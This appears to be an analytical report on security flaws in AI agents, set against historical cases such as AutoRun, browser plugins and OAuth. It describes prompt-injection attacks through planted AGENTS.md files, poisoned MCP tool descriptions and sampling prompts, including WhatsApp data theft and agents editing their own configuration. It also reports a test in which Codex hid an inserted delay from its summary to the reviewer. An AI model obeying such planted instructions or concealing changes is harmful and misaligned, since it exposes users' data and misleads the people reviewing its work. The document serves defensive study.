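Microsoft left AutoRun on for CDs, so Windows still had to tell CD drives from USB sticks, and it relied on what each device reported about itself. Microsoft acknowledged in 2009 that some USB sticks could report themselves as CD drives and that Windows would treat them as such. Some manufacturers openly used this to keep their software starting automatically.

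In 2014 the security researchers Karsten Nohl and Jakob Lell demonstrated a much broader version of the problem, which they called BadUSB. A USB stick contains a small controller chip, and software on that chip tells the computer what kind of device the stick is. Nohl and Lell rewrote this software so that an ordinary-looking stick identified itself as a keyboard. It could then send keystrokes, which the computer carried out as if the user had typed them.

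Turning AutoRun off does not stop a USB stick with altered software from acting as a keyboard, because computers are designed to accept a keyboard as soon as someone plugs it in. Scanning the stick's files doesn't help either, since the altered software is on the controller chip. A computer could ask for permission before accepting a new keyboard, but that is awkward when the user has no other keyboard. Checking each device's identity would require credentials that existing devices lack.

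BadUSB is a design flaw because a USB device reports its own type and the computer accepts this without checking. If changing a default setting in an agent standard would stop an attack and still leave the feature useful, the problem resembles AutoRun and the remedy is fairly easy. Otherwise, it resembles BadUSB, and a safer default will help only a little.

### Instruction files in the Downloads folder

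Like autorun.inf, AGENTS.md is a text file with a fixed name that software looks for and acts on. A coding agent typically reads AGENTS.md when it starts in a folder. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an attack that exploits this.

The company, which sells monitoring for AI agents, had stopped a customer's agent from installing function-color, a package known to be malicious. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent was running. According to VPNLab's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026), the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines and, near the end, presented the installation as a routine step before starting work. Nobody could determine how the file had got there.

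The AGENTS.md file may have come from a website, since a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click and choose the file's name. To test this, Forever Security set up a page that delivered the customer's actual file to an isolated virtual machine, then started OpenAI's Codex in the Downloads folder. VPNLab reports that Codex followed the file and ran the malicious package in more than 90% of attempts. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) notes that similar files also hijacked Anthropic's Claude Code. A planted file could also make an agent hand over the user's login token.

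The 90% success rate applies only once an agent has started in a folder that contains the file. A user's risk also depends on how often they visit malicious pages and how often they start agents in Downloads. Forever Security found that about half of its customers run an agent there, and it counted more than 1,300 such Claude Code sessions. But a company may be included in that half because of a single careless employee, and companies that buy agent monitoring probably use agents more than most. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, cautions that the figures come only from Forever Security and that its post also serves as advertising.

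Forever Security concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed. Microsoft described AutoRun in much the same way but still restricted it. Agents could follow instruction files only in folders the user has approved, with Downloads never approved by default. Windows and macOS also mark files that arrive through a browser and ask for confirmation before running a marked program. An agent could check for the same mark before following an instruction file. Neither change would interfere with the normal use of AGENTS.md in a software project, so the Downloads attack looks much more like AutoRun than like BadUSB.

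David advises users never to start an agent in Downloads or in any folder they don't control. The advice is sound, but like the AutoRun fix Microsoft offered through its Download Center, it will protect few people because users have to act on it themselves.

Restricting one folder would leave other routes open. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a malicious code library wrote its own AGENTS.md file into a project. Codex then inserted a five-minute delay into the program it was working on and left the change out of its summary for the human reviewer. OpenAI replied that this adds little to the risk of a compromised library. That is partly right, since such a library can already run its own code. But the attack also corrupts the agent's summary, which is one of the things a reviewer would use to notice the damage.

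An instruction file can also arrive with a project from elsewhere. Prompt Security's *When your repo starts talking* points out that the editor Visual Studio Code automatically includes AGENTS.md in the agent's context. In the company's demonstration, a harmless-looking file led an agent to email internal data to an outsider. The company also objects that the AGENTS.md format itself makes it expected behaviour for agents to run the listed commands automatically. If so, products that follow the format will tend to be exposed to the same kind of attack.

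The convention has also extended attackers' reach. Codex and Cursor already read AGENTS.md, while Claude Code had its own file, CLAUDE.md. According to Cornelißen, since September 2026 Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md in folders without a CLAUDE.md. This saves developers from maintaining two files, but it also lets an attacker target all three tools in those folders by planting a single file.

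The AutoRun comparison fails in one important respect, because AutoRun worms copied themselves to every USB stick they could reach, whereas the file in Forever Security's tests did not spread from one Downloads folder to another. It could harm many people if a popular website delivered it, but each victim would have to get it directly from that website or another source. An agent may also decline to follow a planted file, as Codex did in some attempts, while Windows ran whatever autorun.inf named.

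### How MCP starts a local server

An MCP client starts a server over stdio by running a command from a configuration, which might specify the Python interpreter and a script containing a weather server. The official SDKs pass this command to the operating system. If the command starts an MCP server, the client connects to it. If it starts another program, the client reports an error, but that program has already run.

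Running a configured command automatically at start-up causes no trouble while the machine's owner writes the configuration, but it becomes dangerous when somebody else can change the command. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* argues that this happens often and that the SDKs are to blame.

Researchers at OX Security searched widely used AI products for places where input from a user, a network request or a web page could reach the launch command. Their *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists twelve products whose flaws have CVE numbers, which identify entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

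| How an attacker could set the command | Products |
|---|---|
| Through an interface that required no login | GPT Researcher (CVE-2025-65720), Agent Zero (CVE-2026-30624), Fay (CVE-2026-30618), Langchain-Chatchat (CVE-2026-30617), Jaaz (CVE-2026-30616) |
| After logging in | LiteLLM (CVE-2026-30623), LangBot (CVE-2026-54449), Bisheng (CVE-2026-33224) |
| By getting round a filter on commands | Upsonic (CVE-2026-30625), Flowise (CVE-2026-40933) |
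| Through web content that the agent read | Windsurf (CVE-2026-30615) |
| By requesting stdio where the interface did not offer it | DocsGPT (CVE-2026-26015) |

Bisheng required a login, but anyone could register, so an attacker could create an account. In Windsurf, a code editor, hidden instructions in web content led the agent to edit its own MCP configuration, and the new command then ran without any further action by the user. LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, may be the most exposed, although it has no CVE number in the advisory. It accepted configurations without a login, and OX found 915 copies of it on the public internet.

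In its April 2026 summary, OX listed LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT as patched, and Upsonic as having added a warning. It listed the other six products only as reported.

### Which of OX's figures are counts

Among OX's headline figures, the six live platforms on which it ran commands and the flaws with CVE numbers are confirmed cases. The figures of 915 LangFlow installations and more than 7,000 servers count systems that anyone on the internet could reach, but OX did not break into each one.

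The 200,000 in the headline is an estimate of vulnerable installations across the whole ecosystem, including those not on the public internet. Penligent's *MCP STDIO RCE, The Agent Execution Boundary Failed* stresses that this is far from proof that attackers could take over 200,000 servers today, and calls the disclosure "easy to overstate and dangerous to understate". The 150 million figure is an actual count of downloads, but many of those copies will have gone into products where no outsider can change the configuration.

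### Whose job it is to check the command

Both sides agree that the SDKs run whatever command they receive. According to OX Security, Anthropic defended the launch mechanism as a secure default. That defense has some merit, because a server started over stdio need not listen on a network port and so avoids attacks such as DNS rebinding. It is less convincing when the command comes from an untrusted source.

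The dispute is over products that ask the user first, not those like LangFlow, where an outsider could supply the command. Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini-CLI all require at least one click before an agent can edit the MCP configuration, so their makers do not regard the behaviour as a vulnerability. OX replies that users may approve an edit without knowing what it contains. AutoRun gives OX some support, since people who chose "Open folder to view files" had also clicked, and Microsoft decided that the click was not enough. For approval to protect users, the prompt has to show which command will run.

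The main dispute is over who is responsible for checking input. Other companies share Anthropic's view that developers are. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, as saying that validation is the application author's responsibility. The maintainers of FastMCP, a popular library for writing servers, replied that the MCP specification calls for launching a subprocess. The report's author, who sides with OX, is unimpressed that several organisations gave the same answer. Their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because each would have had to do more work if it had answered differently.

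Anthropic's position is normal in software. The security company ARMO points out that many other tools run commands from a configuration file, including Git, Docker and the notebook software Jupyter. It considers OX's research competent but calls the decision to put Anthropic in the headline "a marketing choice". ARMO also sells security products, so it competes with OX, but its examples are easy to check.

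Common practice does not settle whether the SDK should do more. Application developers are better placed to judge a command because they know where it came from, which the SDK cannot know. But developers of at least twelve separate products made the same mistake with the same function, which gives its designers reason to make the mistake harder, even if they did not cause it.

The weakest part of OX Security's case is its claim that a single change to the SDKs would "instantly propagate protection to every downstream library and project". One of its proposals is a list of allowed commands, but Flowise and Upsonic already had such lists, and OX's researchers got round both because some permitted commands can run other commands. Python and the usual tools for launching MCP servers can do this too, so an SDK that blocked them all would be of little use. A safe list would have to specify each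 entire command, including its arguments, and only the developer of each application could write it.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* proposes a more modest change, in which the SDK would refuse commands outside a preset list unless the developer had switched on an option whose name warned that it was unsafe. Microsoft made a similar change to AutoRun, leaving the old behaviour available only to those who deliberately enabled it. The SDK change would help developers who never realised that outsiders could reach the launch command, as may have happened with DocsGPT, where the option to launch a command was missing from the interface but still worked. It would do little for products designed to let users add any server, because their developers would switch the unsafe option on. Those products would still need logins, as well as some form of isolation to contain whatever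 runs.

Isolating commands solves only part of the problem. Some companies told OX Security that commands run inside a sandbox, an environment that keeps them away from other users' data. OX Security accepts that this protects the data, but notes that an attacker could still use the sandbox for free computing power or to disguise the origin of other attacks.

Anthropic left the launch mechanism unchanged but, according to flyingpenguin, revised its security documentation after OX's first report to recommend that developers use stdio "with caution". This guidance does not change the default, so developers who have not read it are no safer than before. OX's findings describe the SDKs as of April 2026. Release notes for later versions can show whether the findings still apply.

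ARMO suggests it is better to compare such tools by how strictly they check a configuration before executing it. Visual Studio Code asks once whether the user trusts a folder and then remembers the answer, even if the files in it change. The command-line tool direnv, which loads settings when a user enters a folder, is stricter. It ties each approval to a fingerprint of the settings file's exact contents, so any edit requires a new approval.

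Agents could use direnv's method for both AGENTS.md files and MCP configurations. A planted file in Downloads would have no approval, and an edit like the one in Windsurf would cancel the file's existing approval. Users would see more approval prompts, however, and the method would not help with LangFlow, where the attacker entered the command and would have approved it.

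## Add-ons that use their host's authority: browser plugins and agent tools

Once an add-on is approved to run, the harm it can do depends on its authority, meaning the files, accounts and network connections it can use. The easiest way to build an add-on is to let it share its host's authority. A video player inside a browser can then open any file the browser can, although it needs almost none of them to play videos.

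Shared authority makes it easy to create a confused deputy, a program that can be induced to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The programmer Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler had permission to write usage records to a protected folder, where the company also kept its billing file. Users could choose a file name for the compiler's debugging output, and when one entered the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to change that file, but the system checked only the compiler's permissions.

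### Plugins with the user's full powers

Early browsers could display text and pictures but not video, animation or interactive programs. In the mid-1990s Netscape introduced NPAPI (the Netscape Plugin Application Programming Interface), which let other companies add these features. When a page contained a Flash animation, the browser loaded the Flash plugin and passed the animation to it. Other browser makers adopted NPAPI too, so a plugin maker could reach most users with little extra work.

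NPAPI plugins were ordinary programs that ran with the user's full permissions. Browsers stopped scripts in a web page from reading the user's files or another site's data, but these restrictions did not apply to plugins, so each plugin's maker had to write their own. The Java plugin, for instance, ran a page's Java programs in a sandbox, and a flaw in that sandbox could give a malicious page access to everything the user could access.

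ActiveX, which Microsoft added to Internet Explorer in 1996, had the same weakness and another of its own. A website could offer the user an ActiveX control, a small Windows program, and Internet Explorer would show who had signed it and ask whether to install it. The signature identified the publisher but did not show that the control was safe. Other websites could send commands to an installed control if its developer had marked it as safe for them to use. If a printer company's control could download and install drivers, a malicious site might use it to install something else. The control would be a confused deputy, because the user had trusted the printer company, not the malicious site.

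Changing browsers gave little protection against a flaw in a popular plugin. The browser market was fairly diverse by the standards of the monoculture debate, but the competing browsers all loaded the same few plugins. In 2012 the Flashback malware infected about 600,000 Macs, largely through a flaw in Java. Oracle had fixed Java in February, but Apple distributed its own version for the Mac and did not release the fix until April. Until then, Mac users with Java switched on were vulnerable in both Safari and Firefox.

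### Sandboxing, click-to-play and removal

Browser makers first tried to limit what plugins could do by sandboxing them. A sandboxed plugin runs as a separate process with few permissions, so an attacker who takes it over needs a second flaw to reach the rest of the computer. Sandboxing was hard under NPAPI because plugins were designed to run with full access. Google therefore developed a replacement interface, and in 2012 it moved Flash in Chrome for Windows to that interface and into a stronger sandbox.

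Click-to-play kept a plugin from running until the user clicked a blank box that the browser showed in place of the plugin's content. This stopped malicious pages from starting a plugin invisibly, but it did little to protect users who clicked because a page promised a video. Mozilla applied click-to-play to current versions of Java in January 2013, when criminals were exploiting a flaw that Oracle had not yet fixed.

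Removing plugin support was the most complete remedy and the slowest. Chrome switched NPAPI off by default in April 2015 and removed it that September. Firefox dropped NPAPI plugins other than Flash in March 2017. Adobe stopped supporting Flash at the end of 2020, and the main browsers then removed it. By then web pages could play video and run complex programs without plugins, so most sites had a replacement.

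The effect of these changes is harder to measure than that of the AutoRun update. Exploit kits, which criminals used to attack visitors to compromised websites, relied heavily on Java and Flash and declined over the same years, but arrests and automatic browser updates probably contributed to the decline too. Still, a flaw in Flash cannot harm users of a browser that is unable to load it.

### South Korea's mandatory plugins

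South Korea found it especially hard to give up plugins because its security rules depended on them. In the late 1990s, US export controls limited the strength of encryption in browsers sold abroad. South Korea's information security agency developed a strong cipher, SEED, and a 1999 law established government-accredited certificates for signing transactions. Regulators later required these certificates for online banking and larger card payments.

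Browsers supported neither SEED nor the certificates, so banks and shops supplied the missing software, mainly as ActiveX controls. The rules made ActiveX almost unavoidable without having to name it. Customers needed Windows and Internet Explorer, and a bank might ask them to install several controls before they could log in. People learned to click "yes" whenever a website prompted them to install something, a habit attackers could exploit.

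The US relaxed its export controls in 2000, and ordinary browsers soon had strong encryption, but the Korean requirement remained. When Microsoft tightened the rules for ActiveX in Windows Vista in 2007, many Korean banking sites did not work with Vista at first, so the safer default looked to Korean customers like a fault in Windows.

The government ended the certificate requirement for online shopping in 2014, after President Park Geun-hye complained that foreign fans of a Korean television drama could not buy the clothes shown in it. The accredited certificates lost their special legal status in December 2020. Even then, customers of many banks still had to install other programs that replaced the ActiveX controls. The security researcher Wladimir Palant reported serious flaws in several of these programs in 2023, and North Korean hackers have used flaws in such software to break into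 Korean organisations.

SEED was a respectable cipher, but it was delivered to customers insecurely. Regulators made the delivery method hard to change by requiring a particular mechanism instead of a level of protection.

### Several servers in one context

Like an NPAPI plugin, a local MCP server normally runs with the user's permissions. A sandbox can reduce those permissions, but a server can also misuse authority it was not given, because its text shares the model's context with text from the other servers.

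A weather server may have no access to the user's email, but its tool description can still tell the model how to use the email tool, for instance by copying every message to a certain address. If the model complies, it calls the email tool with the user's account. Security researchers call this tool shadowing. Willison (2025) connects it with the confused deputy problem, since models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens".

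Running each server in its own sandbox does not prevent shadowing. The Invariant Labs researcher who posts as lbeurerkellner makes this point in *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security* and describes the problem as a special form of indirect prompt injection. Invariant Labs, a security company, coined the term "tool poisoning" for malicious instructions in a tool description. According to *MCPTox* (2025), earlier tests of prompt injection focused on what tools return, whereas a poisoned description influences the model before it calls any tool.

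A malicious server can gain influence in several ways. *MCPGuard* (2025) describes a server that offers a tool with the same name as a trusted tool, so that the client may call the wrong one. Another server puts a "global rule" in a tool's description, for instance that the model must run that tool before any other. In the tests in *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2025), every altered description still had a valid format. The attacker in *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) also follows the protocol and may even build the server with the official SDK. Checking that a server conforms to MCP would catch neither the altered descriptions nor this attacker.

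### The WhatsApp demonstration

In April 2025 Invariant Labs showed how shadowing could expose a user's private messages. In the demonstration, the user had connected an assistant to a legitimate WhatsApp server and to another that claimed to offer a random fact of the day (SmarterArticles, *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised*, 2026).

The fact server first supplied a harmless description, then replaced it with one containing instructions for the model to send WhatsApp conversations to the attacker's phone number. When the assistant next used WhatsApp, it sent the user's message history to that number through the legitimate server, so the attack worked even though the fact server had no WhatsApp login.

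The attack didn't require the model to call the malicious fact tool, because the tool's description was already in the context. A host that asks for approval only when a tool runs would therefore never have asked about it. The host could still ask before sending the WhatsApp message, and that prompt would help if it showed the full text and the recipient's number, and if the user read them. SmarterArticles therefore goes slightly too far in concluding that the attack made approval prompts irrelevant.

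Tying approval to the exact contents of a description, as direnv does with settings files, would have detected the change. It would not stop a server whose description was malicious from the start, unless the user noticed the instruction before approving the description.

The demonstration shows that the attack can work, but not how often it would. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) searched 1,360 public MCP servers for tools that could enable similar attacks. It found that an attacker could use 1,062 of the 12,230 tools (8.7%) in a multi-stage theft of private data. These tools were spread across 370 of the servers (27.2%). The figures don't measure actual thefts, which also require a suitable combination of tools in one session and a model that follows the planted instructions.

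### Does MCP make attacks more likely to succeed?

A custom agent can also put text from many tools into one context, so shadowing alone does not show that MCP increases the risk. Maloyan and Namiot tried to measure the difference using 847 attack scenarios. They adapted 312 from InjecAgent and 398 from AgentDojo, two existing collections of security tests for agents, and wrote the other 137 to target features of MCP.

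The researchers' agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Four MCP servers provided access to files, Git, a database and the messaging service Slack, and a fifth was malicious. For comparison, the researchers gave agents equivalent tools through direct function calls, using the same attack text and prompting method and adding a delay to match MCP's.

| Type of attack | Success with direct calls | Success through MCP | Difference in percentage points |
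|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in retrieved content | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
| One server influencing another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Prompt sent by a server through sampling | not applicable | 67.2% | – |

Maloyan and Namiot summarise the effect as an increase of 23–41%, but these figures are percentage points, and the range omits the smallest difference in their results. The relative increase is larger, since attacks from one server on another succeeded three times as often through MCP. The averages for all attacks, 26.4% for direct calls and 52.8% for MCP, are less dependable because they cannot cover the same mix of attacks. Any mix of the three shared attack types that gives 26.4% for direct calls gives more than 53% for MCP.

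The main difficulty is explaining why the same attack text worked so much better through MCP if the direct calls also put every tool's output into one context. The experiment did not switch individual features of MCP on and off, so it cannot identify which of them made the difference. Until another team reproduces the comparison and isolates the cause, the experiment is moderate evidence that MCP increases the risk and weak evidence about how.

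The sampling result has a clearer explanation. Sampling let a server ask the host's model to answer a prompt. The server could label its prompt as coming from the user, and none of the three hosts that Maloyan and Namiot examined visibly distinguished these prompts from the user's own. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports that the July 2026 version of the protocol removes prompts initiated by servers, so the 67.2% figure applies to products that still support sampling under an older version.

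### Where the 78.3% figure comes from

Articles about MCP security often cite a 78.3% success rate for attacks on agents connected to five servers. The figure comes from another of Maloyan and Namiot's tests, in which they varied the number of servers and gave the attacker control of one.

| Result with one server compromised | 1 server | 2 servers | 3 servers | 5 servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 47.8% | 58.4% | 67.1% | 78.3% |
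| Attacks that spread to another server's operations | not applicable | 34.2% | 51.8% | 72.4% |

The 78.3% figure is the success rate of laboratory attacks on models released in 2024, in which the attacker already controlled a server. It does not measure how likely someone with five servers is to be attacked. The test also had no comparison without MCP. Five servers offer more tools to misuse than one does, so an agent with five custom connectors might show a similar rise. The figure therefore supports the advice to connect fewer servers, but it does not show that MCP causes the danger.

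### AttestMCP and the price of isolation

Maloyan and Namiot propose an extension called AttestMCP. A recognised authority would issue each server a certificate listing what the server may do, and every message would carry a code proving which server sent it. Sampling prompts would show their origin, and data could pass from one server to another only with the user's permission. The checks would add about 8 milliseconds to each message, a short delay compared with the time a model takes to respond.

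In the paper's tests, AttestMCP reduced the overall attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%, and the rate for attacks between servers from 61.3% to 8.7%. The 8.7% figure may hold only when data is never allowed to pass between servers, because a separate table comparing ways of isolating servers gives that rate only under that condition.

| Rule for data passing between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
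|---|---|---|
| No restriction, as in MCP | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| The user must approve | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Forbidden | 8.7% | 61.8% |

AttestMCP prompts the user by default, so 31.7% looks like the better estimate for ordinary use. Even that figure assumes people read the prompts carefully, as Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge. Blocking data flow between servers prevents many useful tasks, such as reading a settings file and then querying the database it names. A simpler measure, instructing the model not to pass data between servers without confirmation, only reduced the attack success rate from 61.3% to 47.2%.

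A certificate can prove that a message came from the weather server, but not that its text is harmless. The researchers did not test AttestMCP against attackers who tried to get round it, so how it would fare against them is unknown. The authorities that issue certificates would also become hubs, and an intruder who took one over could vouch for malicious servers. While most servers lack certificates, users would probably choose the setting that accepts uncertified servers with a warning, which would remove much of the benefit.

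### The same flaw at Google, JPMorgan and three other organisations

MCP servers can be confused deputies too. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets a server to send a request that the attacker could not send directly. Suppose an MCP server runs on a company's cloud account and fetches web pages for an agent. A planted instruction leads the agent to ask it to fetch the address 169.254.169.254. On many cloud machines, that address provides credentials for the account, but only to software on the machine itself. Because the MCP server runs on that machine, it fetches the credentials and returns them to the agent, which the attacker may already be influencing.

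In October 2026 the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin announced that five organisations had fixed this type of flaw after he reported it to them. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists them as Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate DINUM, and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. Mohiuddin also reported findings in five US federal servers, and those findings were still unresolved.

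Google's case shows why the flaw is easy to miss. Its toolbox for connecting agents to databases partly checked user input but did not control redirects, in which a website answers a request by pointing to another address, according to *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. An attacker could supply an acceptable path that redirected to a forbidden destination. Google's fix restricts the addresses the server may contact and guards against DNS rebinding.

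JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documents. One accepted only approved domains, while the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon Web Services project that, according to Mohiuddin, never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the flaw appeared during the adaptation.

### Does the repetition show a structural cause?

Mohiuddin had argued in May 2026 that the problem was structural, and predicted that teams with no code or owner in common would all produce it. He regards the five cases as confirmation. The prediction came true, but it would also have come true if developers in general often forget to check addresses.

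Several security specialists see these flaws in agent tools as familiar web vulnerabilities. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* calls them "old web vulnerabilities in new packaging". *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* (2026) says that web security engineers have been checking for server-side request forgery (SSRF) since 2017 and criticises MCP developers for failing to learn from them. Akamai found different flaws in three other MCP servers, including one that let attackers insert database commands, and attributes them to a familiar kind of weak validation.

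A case outside MCP supports the critics by showing that the same mistake can happen without the protocol. Barnes (2026), in *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes*, describes an SSRF flaw in a general toolkit for adding AI to web applications. Two of the toolkit's adapters accepted a file's address from the user and fetched the file without checking the address. The toolkit's separate MCP package also had a security flaw, but of a different type.

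The number of cases is weaker evidence for a structural explanation than it seems. *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* reports that BlueRock Security scanned more than 7,000 public MCP servers and found 36.7% potentially vulnerable to SSRF. At that rate, about five of any 14 servers tested would be expected to have the flaw, whatever its cause. To support a structural explanation, the rate would have to be higher among MCP servers than among comparable software that fetches URLs without using MCP.

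The best argument in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, is that servers assume tool calls come from an authorised host with vetted inputs. A developer building a web form knows that strangers will fill it in, but the developer of an MCP server may think of the caller as the user's own assistant and forget that anyone whose text reaches the model can influence the address it requests. MCP's design could plausibly encourage this mistake. The draft also cites reports of server-side request forgery (SSRF) in an example server from the MCP project itself, which other developers may have copied.

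The same draft is less convincing when it blames the specification for having no binding security requirements. The rule on Origin headers is one such requirement, and 2025 versions of the specification also state that servers MUST validate all tool inputs, though they do not explain how to validate a web address. Corgea's *Spring AI MCP Security* describes a library that omitted mandatory protections against SSRF when fetching login information. According to Averlon's *CVE-2026-11624*, Google's toolbox accepted requests from any origin by default, and later versions kept that default but added a warning, to avoid breaking existing installations. In both cases, developers did not fully apply the official guidance.

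A change to the official SDKs would probably not have protected these five servers, because each server's own code made the unsafe request. The five cases therefore look like a common mistake that MCP may encourage rather than one shared flaw. Comparing MCP tools with ordinary web services written by the same teams would show how much MCP contributes. An SDK could still help developers by supplying a function, for those who choose to use it, that fetches addresses safely by checking the destination when it connects and again after each redirect.

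### Code that runs and text that persuades

The browser precedent works well for local MCP servers, which run code with the user's permissions and which a sandbox can restrict. It works less well for tool descriptions. Gaire and colleagues write in their survey that "what the model understands can be as dangerous as what the code executes". A poisoned description only has to influence the model's behavior, whereas a malicious plugin had to execute code or exploit a flaw in code.

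This difference weakens the defences that worked for plugins. In the WhatsApp demonstration, a sandbox around the fact server would not have stopped the message, which left through the WhatsApp server. Click-to-play kept a plugin from starting until the user clicked, but a tool's description can affect an agent even if the tool never runs. Removing plugins worked because web pages gained other ways to play video. Agents have no comparable substitute for reading text from tools, because that is how they learn what each tool does and what it returned.

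Browsers also keep websites strictly apart by labeling each page with its origin and preventing a script from one origin from reading another's data. *MCP-DPT* (2026) borrows this idea when it classifies the manipulation of a trusted server's tools as a "cross-origin violation". A host can label text with the server it came from, but the model combines all the text when it produces its next action, so the labels do not reliably show which text caused a tool call. The host can still apply rules outside the model, such as blocking tools that send data out once the session contains text from an untrusted server, though such rules will also block some legitimate tasks.

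Attacks that rely on persuasion often fail. In the sampling tests, they succeeded 58.3% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 72.1% against Llama 3.1 70B, so a better model can reduce the danger without any change to MCP. But an attacker who can try repeatedly may still succeed, and users cannot tell in advance which wording will work.

The July 2026 version of MCP also brings code back into the interface through MCP Apps, which let servers supply interactive screens for the host to display. SC Media reports that these create a risk of cross-site scripting, a web attack in which malicious code runs inside a trusted page. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) argues that the new version leaves more of the enforcement to developers. Browsers are meanwhile gaining WebMCP, which lets websites offer tools to an agent in the browser, so an agent that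 visits a page with WebMCP may encounter tool descriptions from a site its user has never approved. *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* (Montti, 2026) reports a warning in Google's guidance for Chrome that such tools can manipulate agents.

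## Delegated access with optional safeguards: OAuth and agent authorization

A sandbox can limit which files a tool reads on the user's machine, but the user's mail and calendar are usually on another company's servers. An agent that logged in there with the user's password would control the whole account until the user changed the password, which would lock out every other program that relied on it. The usual alternative is OAuth, a standard for delegated access. It lets a user authorize one program to act on an account, within stated limits, without giving it the password.

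OAuth 2.0 came out in 2012, and MCP adopted OAuth for remote servers in March 2025. By then, attackers and researchers had spent more than a decade learning which of OAuth's optional safeguards people leave out.

### One login, step by step

OAuth has four roles. The resource owner is the user, and the client is the program that requests access. The resource server holds the data, and the authorization server handles the login and issues credentials. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the MCP client acts as the OAuth client and a protected MCP server acts as the resource server. The authorization server may belong to the same company as the MCP server or to a different one.

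Suppose an assistant needs to read a user's calendar through a remote MCP server:

1. The client sends a request without credentials. The calendar server refuses it and replies with an address where the client can find out which authorization server to use.
2. The client obtains a client ID, which identifies it to that authorization server, and generates a random secret for this login.
3. The client opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser. The link contains the client ID, the permissions it wants (called scopes), the address of the calendar server and a fingerprint of the secret.
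4. The user logs in and agrees to let the assistant read the calendar.
5. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a temporary authorization code.
6. The client sends the code and the secret to the authorization server, which checks the secret against the fingerprint and returns an access token.
7. The client attaches the token to each request it makes to the calendar server.

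An access token is a credential that lets software act on an account without the password. The authorization server can limit the token to read-only access, make it expire, or revoke it without affecting other programs' access. The server often also issues a refresh token, which the software can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again.

The secret in steps 2 and 6 is part of PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), an extension added to OAuth in 2015. The secret prevents someone who intercepts the code from redeeming it. The access token usually has no such protection because it is a bearer token, meaning that anyone who holds it can use it.

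### Hammer's objection to OAuth 2.0

A standard is underspecified if it permits both safe and unsafe implementations. Eran Hammer, the lead author of OAuth 2.0, thought it so badly underspecified that he resigned in June 2012 and took his name off the standard. He explained why in *OAuth 2.0 and the Road to Hell*, a blog post that the GitHub user Strubbl (2017) preserved.

Under OAuth 1.0, a client had to sign its requests and present its own credentials along with the token. Version 2.0 dropped both requirements and relied on the encrypted connection, so a thief could do more with a stolen token. Hammer also listed a dozen matters that the working group had left open, and wrote that as a result "pretty much anything can be called OAuth 2.0 compliant". The standard did not require a particular type of token, an expiry date on tokens or a particular way for a client to prove its identity.

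Hammer expected developers with a deep understanding of web security to produce secure implementations of OAuth 2.0, and most other developers to produce insecure ones. This is a serious criticism, since most of the people who implement the standard will not be security specialists.

The case for flexibility is that clients differ. A web server can keep a long-term secret, but an app on a million phones cannot, because anyone can extract the secret from a copy. A bank needs stricter checks than a game. Developers had also found the signatures in OAuth 1.0 hard to implement correctly. A stricter standard might have suited fewer companies, and the rest could have kept asking users for their passwords. Google and other large providers were already running OAuth 2.0 successfully when Hammer resigned.

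Hammer predicted both wide adoption and major security failures within a couple of years. Dark Reading reported what may have been an early example of such a failure, an attack by the researcher Egor Homakov that could obtain credentials for any application the user had authorised on Facebook. The attack also needed a bug in the Chrome browser, so OAuth was only part of the cause.

Later advice from OAuth's maintainers is better evidence. *OAuth 2.0 Threat Model and Security Considerations* (Lodderstedt, McGloin and Hunt, 2013) described many of the known threats, but it was informational and not binding. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reported that attackers were still exploiting known weaknesses. It required PKCE for clients that cannot keep a secret and banned an option in which users typed their passwords into the client.

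Hammer was therefore largely right about security, but he was too pessimistic about what could be done afterwards. The maintainers tightened a flexible standard without replacing it, though this took them more than a decade.

### The Google Docs worm

On 3 May 2017, Gmail users began receiving invitations to open a document, often from people they knew. The link led to a genuine Google page, where an attacker's application named "Google Docs" asked for permission to manage the user's email and contacts. When a user agreed, the application received an access token and sent the same invitation to the user's contacts.

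OAuth worked as designed during the attack. Users gave their passwords only to Google, and two-factor login did not help because the real account owner was logging in. The attack succeeded because Google let an outsider register an application under the name of a Google product, which OAuth 2.0 did not prohibit. The developer André DeMarre had described this kind of attack on the OAuth working group's mailing list in 2011.

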